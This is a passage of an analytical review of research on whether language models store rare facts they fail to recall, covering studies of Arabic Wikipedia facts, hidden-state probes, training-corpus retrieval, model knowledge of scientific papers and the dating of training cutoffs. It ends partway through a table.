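When a model can't state a rare fact, its weights may not hold the fact, or they may hold it in a form that ordinary questions don't bring out. Developers could supply a missing fact by training on more text about it, but a fact the weights already hold calls for better recall. Evaluators also need to know which problem they are seeing, because a different prompt may bring out a fact that the weights hold.

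Calderon and colleagues concluded that leading models have stored nearly all the rare facts in their benchmark. But in a much larger study, *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts and argued that most of these facts are missing from the models.

### A map of known, weak and unknown facts

The facts concern Arab culture and come from Arabic Wikipedia as it stood in July 2025. GLM-5.2, a language model that was not tested, wrote one question in Arabic and one in English about each fact. The five tested models range from Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to GPT-OSS, with 120 billion. Each model answered every question eight times, and the share of correct answers determined the label, with cut-offs of 75 percent for known and 25 percent for weak.

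| Correct answers out of eight | Label |
|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | Known |
| 2 to 5 | Weak |
| 0 or 1 | Unknown |

The share of facts that were unknown ranged from 67.2 percent for GPT-OSS in English to 93.0 percent for Llama in Arabic. Even for facts from the most viewed tenth of pages, the unknown share was at least 58 percent for every model. In the Gemma 4 family, going from 12 to 31 billion parameters nearly doubled the share of facts known in Arabic, from 6.5 to 12.9 percent, but 83.1 percent were still unknown.

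The software marked an answer correct if it contained an accepted form of the right name or value. Aijaz and colleagues had other language models re-mark samples of the answers and found error rates of 4.6 to 13.4 percent, mostly because the software had rejected correct answers. The true share of unknown facts is therefore probably somewhat lower than measured. But more than half the facts remain unknown even if we subtract the highest error rate from the lowest measured share.

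The unknown labels are very stable. When the team drew eight new answers from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma for each of 5,004 facts, 98.9 percent of unknown facts kept their label, compared with 93.3 percent of known facts and 59.6 percent of weak ones. A single answer is often enough to identify an unknown fact. When a model's one answer was wrong, the full set of eight gave the label "unknown" 91 to 97 percent of the time, while calling every fact unknown would have been right 71 to 88 percent of the time. Separating known from weak facts took at least four answers.

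These results show that the models fail consistently, which is useful for setting an evaluation threshold, but not why they fail. A model could fail just as consistently on a fact it has stored but can't recall as on one it never learned.

### What the overlap between models shows

Aijaz and colleagues compared which facts the models knew and which they didn't, measuring overlap as the number of facts in both models' sets divided by the number in either. Between models from different families, the unknown sets overlapped by 0.75 to 0.91, and the known sets by only 0.16 to 0.61. Of the facts unknown to one model, 76 to 99 percent were also unknown to another. Predicting that the second model lacks the facts the first one lacks is therefore correct 4 to 22 percentage points more often than predicting that it lacks every fact.

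Much of the contrast comes from the sizes of the sets. If two models independently miss shares *a* and *b* of the facts, the expected overlap of their unknown sets is

$$J = \frac{ab}{a+b-ab}$$

By chance alone, the unknown sets of two models that each miss 85 percent would have an overlap of 0.74, while the known sets of two models that each know 10 percent would have an overlap of only 0.05. In Arabic, the unknown sets overlapped 1.1 to 1.6 times as much as chance predicts, and the known sets 5 to 12 times as much. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that the models therefore share more of their knowledge than the paper's title suggests. But they care more about the absolute overlap because it determines whether one model's map can be used in place of another's.

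They also suggest that a shared gap in the training data could explain the shared ignorance. That is plausible, but a shared recall problem would produce the same results. Suppose a fact appears in only one sentence of one Arabic article. Every model trained on that article sees the same wording, and they might all store the fact but fail to recall it.

### Answers that never appear

Aijaz and colleagues consider the objection that, since developers commonly train on Wikipedia, the models had stored these facts but couldn't produce them in answer to these questions. They reply that the right answer hardly ever appears, since all eight answers were wrong for 91 to 98 percent of the unknown facts.

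Eight answers are too few to rule out weak recall. A model that gives the right answer 5 percent of the time has a 66 percent chance (0.95 to the eighth power) of never giving it in eight attempts. A larger sample would fix this, but a model can also rank an answer above the alternatives internally and still almost never produce it.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested for this in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked about 1,700 questions, such as who published a singer's records or who wrote a book, and drew 1,000 answers to each. They then trained a simple classifier to judge candidate answers from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. For each question, they measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one:

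$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer}}$$

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. There were two correct candidate answers and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The classifier ranked the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, but ranking by how likely Gemma 2 was to generate each answer put the correct one higher in only three, because the model was very likely to generate "BMW".

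For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the candidates for these questions, the classifier ranked it above every wrong one for about one in six of them, or 9 percent of all questions. Under a stricter rule, which also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1 percent, the figure was 7.2 percent of all questions.

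So a model can hold a trace of a fact that it never gives in an answer. But for most of the questions the models never got right, the classifier found no trace. A better classifier might find more, so the number of traces found is a minimum.

Recognition tests suggest that a larger share of the missing knowledge is out of reach rather than absent. In *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026), models that failed to recall a fact still passed a recognition question about it 37.8 percent of the time, though some of those successes may be guesses. The models failed both tests in the other 62.2 percent of cases.

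### What hidden states can predict

As further evidence, Aijaz and colleagues recorded the hidden states of three models at the end of each question, before the model began to answer. They trained a classifier on these states to separate facts the model knew from facts it never answered correctly in eight attempts. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.89 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Predicting from question length or page popularity alone gave at most 0.60, so the classifier must have used something else.

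However, the classifier learned from labels that depend only on the models' answers. These labels group facts a model lacks with facts it has but fails to recall, so the classifier could not learn to tell them apart. It can predict that a model will fail without detecting whether the model has the fact.

*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) looked for that difference directly by comparing cases where a model couldn't name something but recognised the right answer with cases where it could do neither. Signals computed from the models separated successes from failures, but they didn't reliably show whether a model would recognise an answer it had failed to name. A classifier like the one Aijaz and colleagues trained could therefore work very well even if many of the facts counted as unknown were in the weights.

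Neither of their arguments rules out a recall failure. They partly concede this when they write that the gap is real for practical purposes whichever explanation is right. That is reasonable for an engineer deciding when a model should search for an answer, but an evaluator has more reason to worry about facts that the model could recall with a different prompt.

### What thinking brings back

Another part of the same study gives a better argument for absence. If the models had stored many of these facts, letting them think before answering should help them recall some. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning can produce correct answers that are otherwise effectively unreachable.

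On the Arabic questions, thinking raised the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4's share of known facts only from 6.5 to 9.0 percent. The net gain equals about 2.7 percent of the facts that were unknown without thinking. GPT-OSS also gained little from longer reasoning. With about twenty times as many reasoning tokens, its share of known facts on a subset of the Arabic questions rose from 11.5 to 16.1 percent.

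Calderon and colleagues reported results for Gemma 3, an earlier model the same size as the smaller Gemma 4. With thinking, Gemma 3 recovered about 18 percent of the facts it had encoded but not directly recalled. If Gemma 4 recovered stored facts at that rate, stored facts would make up only about 15 percent of the Arabic facts it missed.

This calculation is rough because the two studies define success differently and thinking may work less well on rarer facts. The net gain also hides any facts that the model got right without thinking but wrong with it. About 7 percent of the Arabic questions drop out because the model ran out of room before answering. When Aijaz and colleagues gave it more room on a sample of these, it knew only 1.3 percent of the answers. The thinking results suggest that most of the unknown facts are absent, or at least much harder to reach than those in the smaller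 benchmark.

### Comparing the two studies

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the answer.

| | Aijaz and colleagues | Calderon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 791,060 about Arab culture, spread across 13 subject areas and ten levels of popularity | 2,150 on general topics, from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages |
| Languages | Arabic and English | English |
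| Models | Five open models, 8 to 120 billion parameters | Thirteen models, including leading closed ones |
| Context supplied | None | The preceding text, in the two tests of encoding |
| Success | Known: at least six of eight answers correct on one question | Encoded: more than half correct on either context task. Known: more than half correct on each of four ordinary questions |

The most important difference is that Aijaz and colleagues never gave a model the passage that states a fact and asked it to complete the sentence, so they didn't measure encoding in the sense used here. They count every fact the model couldn't recall as unknown, even if it had encoded the fact. In the smaller study, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters failed to directly recall about 76 percent of the facts, but it had encoded slightly more than half of the ones it failed on. Its failures on reverse questions account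 for some of these encoded facts that it couldn't recall.

But the facts also differ. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could measure encoding even in small models. Opening paragraphs also tend to hold the facts that other texts repeat. The Arabic Wikipedia facts were harder even on ordinary questions. Without thinking, the older Gemma 3 passed all four questions about 23.8 percent of the benchmark facts. The newer Gemma 4 of the same size had one question per fact, though with a higher pass mark, and passed it in English for only 10.0 percent of the Arab-culture facts.

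Only the leading closed models encoded nearly all the facts. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters encoded 64 percent. The gap between popular and rare facts was much larger in recall than in encoding for all thirteen models except the three smallest Gemma models. Aijaz and colleagues tested open models, some of them similar in size to these Gemma models, so their results don't contradict the claim that a leading closed model has stored most rare facts on Wikipedia.

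Language probably contributes as well. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* found that small models trained on English and Arabic hardly transferred facts between the two, so a model could learn a fact from an Arabic article and still fail the English question. That can't be the whole explanation, because models did slightly worse on the Arabic questions than on the English ones. They may have been trained on too little Arabic text about these subjects. Aijaz and colleagues didn't examine the models' training data, so they can't say how often the facts appeared there.

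These differences are enough to reconcile the studies. Large closed models may have stored most facts that appear prominently on Wikipedia, while smaller open models may never have learned most facts from less widely repeated articles. Neither study tested a large closed model on the more obscure facts, which are more like the nitrogen result.

### Searching the training corpus

Another way to find out what training left unused is to let a model search the text it trained on. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) trained five models with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters on open datasets of web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia and mathematics, then let the models search the same datasets while answering questions.

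On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, searching raised the smallest model's accuracy from 48.7 to 60.6 percent and the largest model's from 76.3 to 81.9 percent. To express these gains in computing power, the team fitted a curve to the models' accuracy without search. If a model trained with compute *C* does as well with search as one trained with compute *C\** does without it, then

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{C^*}{C}$$

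The average multiplier was 4.86, so searching helped about as much as training with nearly five times the compute. For the largest model, it was only 2.88.

The datasets included text that the smaller models hadn't trained on, which could explain some of the gain. So Fang and colleagues limited the smallest model's search to the exact text it had trained on. It still scored 58.6 percent on MMLU, about 10 points higher than without search. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, it got 33.9 percent right with search. Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model with much more training, got only 1.5 percent without search. The smaller model had almost certainly trained on many answers that it couldn't recall.

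Missing text can't explain these failures. But the test doesn't distinguish facts the model never learned from facts it stored but couldn't recall, because the retrieved passage usually states the answer, so the model only has to read it. The completion test avoids this problem by leaving the answer out.

The MMLU gains also reflect more than memory. The average multiplier was 6.2 in science and mathematics and 2.5 in the humanities. Fang and colleagues suggest that scientific knowledge may be harder to absorb in training, but also that extra text may help a model work through a problem. Some retrieved documents contained the exam questions, but removing those documents made little difference on MMLU.

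Llama 3.1 8B improved far more on SimpleQA, from 1.5 to 74.0 percent, when it searched all the datasets. This is weaker evidence about unused training text, because Meta hasn't disclosed what the model trained on and the team's copy of Wikipedia dated from June 2025, after the model's release. The model still reached 55.4 percent with a standard copy from November 2023, and 69.0 percent with the team's 2025 copy, which kept more tables and information boxes. Some of this difference comes from newer articles, but some supports the coverage view, since standard extraction often drops these parts.

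### An experiment that would decide

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to test the same rare facts with and without their original context, on a model whose training texts they can count. The Wikipedia-trained models from Gottesman and colleagues are well suited to this because the team can look up when a model processed each passage, and it saved a copy of the model every 1,000 training steps.

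Researchers could choose facts that appear in only one to ten training passages and test each model before it is trained on any of those passages, then again at the end of training. They would give the model the original passage up to the answer and, separately, ask it ordinary questions about the fact. Both tests should have the same number of tasks and the same pass mark, so that the scoring doesn't favour encoding.

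Testing the earlier copy would show how often the model can infer an answer it hasn't yet seen. If *g* is the share of completions it gets right before training on the passages and *s* the share afterwards, a simple estimate of the share it has stored is

$$\text{stored} = \frac{s-g}{1-g}$$

Suppose completions rise from 10 to 37 percent, so the estimate is 30 percent. If correct answers to the ordinary questions rise only from 0 to 8 percent over the same period, most of the stored facts are out of reach. If completions stay near 10 percent, the model probably never stored the facts, or forgot them before training ended.

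*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) offers another test of recall, which supplies the first token of the right answer and compares its effect with that of equally likely first tokens from wrong answers. If only the right token leads the model to the full answer, the model has probably stored it. The test works better for names than for numbers, because a number such as "38" may be a single token, and supplying it would reveal the whole answer.

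The experiment's main weakness is that its models have at most a billion parameters, and larger models may store facts after fewer exposures. Researchers could repeat it on Olmo 3, whose much larger corpus is also public, though counting mentions there would be harder. Gottesman and colleagues tested ordinary text search on their own corpus. When they searched for every known name of a person or thing and ignored capitalization, as few as 27 percent of the passages they found were about the right one. Unusual names such as *tavR* would produce far fewer wrong matches, so specialist facts may be among the easiest to count.

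## What models know of scientific papers

Most of the evidence that models store rare facts comes from Wikipedia, and it may not carry over to research papers. People who mention a band or a stadium usually say something about it, but people who cite a paper often just list it as a reference for a sentence about something else. A paper's title could therefore appear many times in a model's training data without the model learning what the paper found.

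### Four levels of knowledge

A model can know a paper at four levels, shown here for the nitrogen preprint.

| What the model knows | A question that tests it | Texts that state it |
|---|---|---|
| That the paper exists | Has anyone tested how *tavR* affects nitrogen fixation? | The preprint, its abstract page and twelve citing papers |
| Its bibliographic record | Who wrote the paper, and when and where did it appear? | The same 14 texts |
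| Its main finding | What happens to nitrogen fixation without *tavR*? | The preprint, its abstract page and the citing papers that describe the result |
| Its methods and numbers | How far does fixation fall, and how did the laboratory measure it? | Five texts for the 38 percent, probably only the preprint for the method |

All twelve citing papers repeat the bibliographic record, but only three repeat the 38 percent figure, so an extra citation usually improves a model's knowledge of the title more than its knowledge of the result. Some developers remove reference lists, which eliminates much of the title's advantage. When a corpus has only the abstract, knowledge of the method suffers most. A model can also learn these things out of order. For example, it might learn from a textbook that *tavR* affects nitrogen fixation but never learn which paper showed it.

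Even testing whether a model knows that a paper exists is hard, because the model can guess that someone has probably studied a plausible question. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave models research questions with lists of papers. When the list left out the paper that answered the question, OpenAI's Astra still treated 45 percent of the questions as already studied. It did so for none of the open questions whose lists contained only related papers, which suggests that it knew of the missing papers rather than guessing.

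The researchers also wrote open questions by putting real terms into a fixed template. The share of answers that implied earlier work rose from 1 percent for nonsensical combinations to 7 percent for far-fetched ones and 19 percent for plausible ones. An answer that someone has studied *tavR* may therefore reflect how well the terms go together. The researchers separately checked whether each model could name the paper, which is much harder to guess.

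### Citation counts and bibliographic records

In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) tested whether GPT-4.1 reproduces the records of highly cited papers more accurately than those of less cited ones. An extended version, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), analyses the same 100 records in more detail, so the two papers report a single experiment.

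Niimi asked the model, without search, to suggest five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics and looked up every suggestion in Google Scholar. Of the 100 suggestions, 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but contained errors, and 17 matched no paper.

For 81 of the real papers, Niimi measured how similar the generated record was to the true one. Software turned both records into lists of numbers representing their meaning and compared the lists, with a score of 1 for a perfect match. The scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the papers' citation counts. But similarity is a lenient measure of accuracy. One record scored 0.798 despite having invented co-authors and the wrong journal, volume and pages.

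Niimi then rescaled the similarities so that the worst record scored 0 and the best scored 1, and fitted a curve. For a paper with *c* citations, the predicted score is

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.360 - 0.523\ln c}}$$

The curve reaches one half at about 90 citations, which Niimi describes as the start of a shift from composing records to recalling them. The earlier version fits the same curve and rounds the result to 100.

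Niimi based the upper threshold, where recall is supposed to become nearly perfect, on a chart rather than the fitted curve. The chart showed scores clustered near 1 from roughly 1,000 citations. The extended version puts the threshold at 1,248, the citation count of the least-cited paper in that cluster, but the fitted curve predicts a score of only 0.80 there. GPT-4.1 also made serious errors on papers with far more citations. It gave the wrong year, journal and pages for the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, which had 12,218 citations. So 1,248 is better understood as the point where near-perfect records begin to appear than as one above which they are reliable.

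The extended version also checks seven parts of each partly wrong record. Titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as citations rose. Co-authors and journals were almost always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable even for highly cited papers. The accuracy of the publication year had almost no correlation with citations (0.04).

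Niimi suggests that the model guesses the year from when a topic was most active. A simpler explanation is the prompt, which asked for "recent" papers and included a sample record with the year 2023. In all four examples of errors in the extended version, the model gave 2023 for a paper published between 2020 and 2022.

Some errors came from mixing up similar papers. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and other researchers have written surveys with similar titles. GPT-4.1 combined the author list from Goodfellow's papers with a survey-like title that belongs to neither. A model can therefore get the details of a highly cited paper wrong if other famous papers resemble it.

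### Why the citation thresholds don't transfer

These thresholds come from one model, one field and papers that the model itself suggested. Half of the suggestions had more than about 818 citations, far above average for a research paper. GPT-4.1 might do much worse if someone else picked papers with 90 citations and asked about them, because the model presumably suggests the papers it has memorized best. The lower threshold also depends on the worst and best records in the sample, since Niimi used them to set the scale.

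Other models differ in size and training data. A developer who removes reference lists from the training data also removes most of the texts that repeat a paper's bibliographic record, so 90 citations could mean far fewer exposures for one model than for another. Niimi collected the citation counts in October 2025, more than a year after GPT-4.1's reported cutoff of June 2024, so they include citations that can't have been in the model's training data. This may matter little if papers that were popular before the cutoff stayed popular afterwards. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) tests the related idea that how well a model recalls a paper predicts the paper's later citations.

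The thresholds are even less useful for predicting knowledge of findings. If a paper has ninety citations, the training data may contain dozens of nearly identical copies of its title and author list but only a few statements of its result. In Li's test, citation counts didn't predict very well which researchers models recognised, and there is less reason to expect them to predict which results models know.

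A model can also know a paper's title, authors and journal without knowing its finding, and vice versa. *EconCausal* (2025) tests 19 models on items from 68 economics and finance papers. Given a setting, a cause and an outcome, the model has to predict the direction of the effect. In a separate check, the closed models gave the paper's title, at least one author and the journal for 22.7 percent of the items, and the open models did so for 0.6 percent. Models that could name a paper were not consistently more likely to predict its result correctly.

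With only 68 items, the check could have missed a modest link. It also required models to name a paper from its content, a task similar to the reverse questions that models did worse on in Calderon and colleagues' tests. A model that can't name the paper may still have learned its finding, and a model that wasn't trained on the paper may infer the direction of the finding from economic theory.

### Questions from papers before and after the cutoff

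One way to allow for guessing is to compare a model's performance on papers published before and after its training cutoff. If the model has retained results from its training data, it should do better on the earlier papers. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with two kinds of question.

Researchers collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from these papers into questions that take more than five steps of reasoning and have a single correct answer. After removing faulty questions, they had 1,643 from 1,098 papers. One question, which doesn't mention its source paper, is how far along a bounded, steadily rising or falling sequence you may have to go to find a stretch where the terms barely change.

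Zhang and colleagues tested eight models without web search, two each from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.19 percentage points after the cutoff (95 percent confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78). It rose for all eight models in physics and for six in mathematics, where it fell by 5.2 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 3.5 points for o3-mini. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 16 results (eight models in two subjects) as independent even though every model answered the same questions.

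A model can't remember papers from after its cutoff better than earlier ones, so something else must have raised the scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the growing number of papers on arXiv may include more trivial ones, which produce easier questions. If so, the easier questions could also have hidden a drop in accuracy on papers the model hadn't seen. Comparing two models on papers published between their cutoffs, as Fezzi did with clinical trials, would remove much of this problem because both models would answer the same questions.

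The other kind of question was a cloze question, in which the models filled in five meaningful terms that o4-mini had removed from each abstract. A separate copy of o4-mini marked the answers. The first three models in the table completed abstracts from an earlier set of mathematics papers, and the other three completed those from 400 of the newly collected papers. The last column is a new estimate, calculated with the formula from the proposed experiment on rare facts, using accuracy after the cutoff as the rate of correct guesses.

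| Model | Correct before cutoff | Correct after cutoff | Estimated share stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1 percent | 42.9 percent | 9 percent |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.1 percent | 41.5 percent | 6 percent |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.9 percent | 30.0 percent | 5 percent |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.0 percent | 37.7 percent | 4 percent |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34.2 percent | 32.7 percent | 2 percent |
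| o4-mini | 49.7 percent | 49.0 percent | 1 percent |

Accuracy fell for every model, but by less than 3 points for the three newer ones. Zhang and colleagues report no significance test for these results. The 400 papers provide about 2,000 blanks, and if half came from each side of the cutoff, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 4 points. So none of the three newer models shows a clear drop. Accuracy fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points for the first three models, and two other ways of scoring their answers also showed drops, so memory is a more plausible explanation for their results.

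A model can fill many of the blanks without any memory of the paper. In one printed example, the first blank hides "symplectic" in "symplectic Schur process", but the full phrase appears later in the same abstract. The fifth blank hides a name that appears in the next sentence. Blanks like these raise accuracy on both sides of the cutoff and shrink any difference due to memory.

Even allowing for this, the results look very different from those for Wikipedia. The leading models that Calderon and colleagues tested had encoded nearly all the facts in their benchmark. The models here correctly filled in about a third to a half of the blanks from papers that could have been in their training data, and did nearly as well on papers that couldn't have been. The comparison is rough because the models are older, the blanks are often technical phrases, and the Wikipedia figures don't subtract correct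 guesses. But it gives no reason to assume that a model that has stored most of Wikipedia has also stored an ordinary paper's abstract.

### Traces of wording or tests of reasoning

For three models, the team used both kinds of question on papers from the same collection. These are the changes in accuracy after the cutoff, in percentage points:

| Model | Reasoning questions, mathematics | Reasoning questions, physics | Cloze questions |
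|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.5 | +5.1 | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +4.1 | +2.5 | −1.5 |
| o4-mini | +1.6 | +3.7 | −0.7 |

Zhang and colleagues think that rewriting a theorem as a new question changes it so much that models no longer connect it with the paper. If so, training leaves traces of the paper's wording but not a result that the model can use. The reasoning questions may instead measure mathematical ability, so that remembering the paper makes little difference to the score.

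The errors fit the second explanation, because they are the kind a model makes when it tries to work out an answer. Of the 500 wrong answers the team read, 51 percent misused a theory or formula, 42 percent misunderstood the problem and 7 percent contained a calculation error. Still, a model that remembered a theorem well could often state the answer without working it out, so the absence of a drop is some evidence that models don't have these theorems ready to use. That evidence is weak because the difficulty may have changed.

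Two further experiments favour the first explanation. Zhang and colleagues reworded 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding test on which earlier researchers had found a clear drop in scores after the cutoff. The solutions stayed the same, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop. The team also reworded multiple-choice questions about dated news events, but not the answer options. The drop shrank from 7.59 to 4.99 points for GPT-4o mini and from 2.65 to 0.62 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while GPT-4 went from a drop of 1.04 points to a gain of 2.81. These questions need knowledge of the event rather than long reasoning, so the original wording does seem to help models recall what they learned. But the team doesn't report how uncertain these changes are, and most of GPT-4o mini's drop remained.

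The team's last piece of evidence is an influence analysis, which estimates how much a training document affects a particular answer. It used OLMo 2 7B, whose training data is public, and 40 arXiv papers from that data. If *f* is the log-probability that the model gives to an answer and *L(z)* is its loss on document *z*, the influence of the document is approximately

$$\text{influence}(z) \approx -\nabla f^{\top}\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

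Here ∇ is the direction in which changing the weights raises a quantity fastest. *G* describes how sharply the loss curves, and the small number *λ*, multiplied by the identity matrix *I*, keeps the calculation stable. The score is high when a little more training on the document would make the answer more probable.

For each paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote one cloze question and one reasoning question, then ranked 10,000 training documents by influence. The source paper ranked first for 77.5 percent of the cloze questions and in the top three for all of them. For the reasoning questions, it ranked first in 17.5 percent of cases and in the top three in 25 percent.

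The cloze results may reflect shared wording rather than the clear recall that Zhang and colleagues infer from them. A cloze question contains most of the paper's abstract, so training on the paper would affect the answer whether or not the model remembers it. The formula would also give a score to a document the model had never trained on, so the analysis could be repeated with 40 similar papers that were not in the training data. If those papers also ranked first for their own cloze questions, the ranking would reflect shared wording rather than memory. Zhang and colleagues also don't report whether OLMo 2 answered the questions correctly.

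The reasoning questions are therefore a poor test of whether a model remembers a paper, and the cloze results are too small to show that it remembers much of the wording. To choose between the two explanations, the team would need to ask the model directly for a paper's result, for example by giving the title and asking what bound the paper proves.

### Tests that name the paper

*SCIENCEMETER* (2025) gives models the titles of papers and measures how a model's scientific knowledge changes when researchers update it with new papers. It uses 5,148 sets of three related papers from ten fields. "Prior" papers appeared at least three months before the model's cutoff, "new" papers at least three months after it, and "future" papers later still. For each paper, GPT-4o wrote one claim that the paper supports and one related claim that it doesn't.

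The researchers test what a model knows before updating it, rather than relying on publication dates alone. They give the model the title of a prior paper with a claim and ask whether the paper supports every detail. They count the claim as known only if the model answers correctly and seems confident. They judge confidence by whether the model asks for more information, whether it answers three paraphrases consistently, and whether its answer sounds confident to GPT-4o. After updates with the best methods, models still judged 85.9 percent of the known claims correctly on average. This figure measures how much of that knowledge the models kept, not the share of older papers they know.

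The check is also so easy that passing it doesn't show that a model remembers a paper. A guess has a 50 percent chance of being right, and the title often reveals the answer. For example, one paper's title mentions fairness between demographic groups and the problems language models have in healthcare. The unsupported claim written for it is that language models perform equally well across all demographic groups. Anyone who had read only the title would confidently reject this claim.

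In a harder task, the model receives only the title and has to state the paper's main claim, which GPT-4o checks against the abstract. A descriptive title can still be enough to guess the claim. To measure this guessing, the researchers also test the model on the new papers before the update. If it judges the claims of these papers, which it can't have seen, nearly as well as those of prior papers, its success on the prior papers is mostly guessing.

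Wen and colleagues found a large difference in a comparison of this kind. Before choosing papers for their test of idea generation, they gave Claude Opus 5 the titles of 849 papers and asked for each paper's problem, method, technical approach and findings. If a title contained a colon, they used only the part before it, so that a descriptive subtitle couldn't help the model. GPT-5.6 Terra scored each answer from 0 to 100 against a summary of the paper.

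The average was 87.9 for papers from November 2025 and fell to 52.6 for December. Wen and colleagues kept 87 papers from May to September 2026 for their main test, and Opus 5 averaged 22.7 on them. They had excluded any paper on which a model scored 80 or more, which lowers this average somewhat, but it still shows roughly how well a model can score by guessing from the title. Recall explains the much higher scores on earlier papers far better than guessing does.

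However, these are among the most widely discussed papers in AI. Each was the top paper of its day on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and vote for papers, so the results are weak evidence that Opus 5 could describe a rarely cited biology preprint. The scoring also allowed for differences in detail, so a model could score well by describing a method and its general benefit, even if it couldn't reproduce any of the measurements.

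Wide coverage of a paper doesn't guarantee that a model connects every well-known fact with it. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) found that models identified only 12 to 18 percent of high-profile retracted articles as retracted. They wrongly gave that label to 0.1 percent of other articles, so the correct answers weren't just guesses. The paper suggests that the models had probably processed news of these retractions several times, but either forgot it or stored it in a way that the article's title and abstract don't usually bring out.

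### Recall of numbers

Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) ran the best direct test of whether a model remembers numbers from ordinary papers, reported in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*. They wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.7 could reproduce published results by reanalysing the original data, so they first checked whether it remembered the results. They gave it the references of 180 papers published between 2009 and 2018, along with one claim from each, and told it not to guess.

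Opus 4.7 reported knowing 14 of the papers. Holtdirk and colleagues compared the effect sizes it gave for these papers with the published ones, using Cohen's *d*, which for two groups is the difference between their averages divided by the typical spread within them. None of the model's values was within 0.20 of the published one. Researchers conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

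With only 14 papers, the true success rate could still be nearly 20 percent. The test is also strict, because the model had to give the main test statistic, the degrees of freedom and the sample size, and an error in any of them could make the calculated effect size wrong. A model that had stored the result in another form, such as a difference in percentages, might fail too. The prompt also asked for the direction of the effect, but the claim already stated it, so a correct direction wouldn't show that the model remembered the paper.

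Holtdirk and colleagues point out that a model may benefit from having seen a study even if it can't state the effect size, for instance by choosing a more suitable analysis. Their test is therefore better at ruling out easy recall of the numbers than at ruling out any influence of training.

Models can recall some exact numbers from specialist sources, such as the clinical trial registry numbers in Fezzi's study. But publications about a trial generally repeat its registry number in the same form, whereas the effect size in a social science paper may appear only once, in a table. Later work that cites the paper often mentions only that the effect was positive.

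## What questions about famous events show about a training cutoff

Before testing whether a model can predict the nitrogen result, an evaluator needs to know whether the preprint could have been in its training data. The reported cutoff is a single date that may not apply equally to news, Wikipedia and papers. Evaluators can check it independently, even for closed models, by asking about dated events. If a model correctly answers that Toran won in March 2024, its training data almost certainly includes text from after the vote. The month in which such correct answers stop should be close to the end of the training data.

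### Finding the month where accuracy falls

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, tested 35 models this way. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and selected stories covered by an average of ten outlets. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to draft about 8,400 questions, and kept the 1,713, about seven per week, whose answers nobody could reliably have predicted. One acceptable question was about the date the actor Adan Canto died. They rejected a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo because it is the same every year, and one from April 2022 about the winner of the 2021 Grand National because the race had been run the year before.

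They told the models to answer "I don't know" instead of speculating. DeepSeek-V3 then scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the correct one. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human raters.

To date the drop in scores, the team used a method called PELT, which cuts a series into stretches with roughly constant averages. In its standard form for this purpose, it chooses the number of cuts *m* and their positions to minimise

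$$\sum_{j=1}^{m+1}\ \sum_{t \in \text{stretch } j} (y_t - \bar{y}_j)^2 \;+\; \beta m$$

Here $y_t$ is the score at time *t*, $\bar{y}_j$ is the average of stretch *j*, and $\beta$ is the penalty for each cut. Suppose a model's accuracy in eight successive months is 80, 82, 78, 80, 30, 28, 32 and 30 percent. Treated as a single stretch, the months average 55, and the squared differences from that average add up to 5,016. A cut after the fourth month reduces the total to 16, and no further cut lowers it by more than 4. With a penalty of 100, the method therefore makes only the first cut, which is the change point.

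The result for xAI's Grok 4 is close to ideal. The model scored about 1.7 on events up to late 2024, then its score fell in two steps, in November 2024 and January 2025. The first drop matches the cutoff xAI reports. When asked directly for its cutoff, the model gave a date about a year too early.

For other models, the detected date depends on size. In three families, the developer reports the same cutoff for a smaller and a larger model, but the last change point differs:

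| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Reported cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion parameters) | January 2024 | May 2024 | August 2024 |
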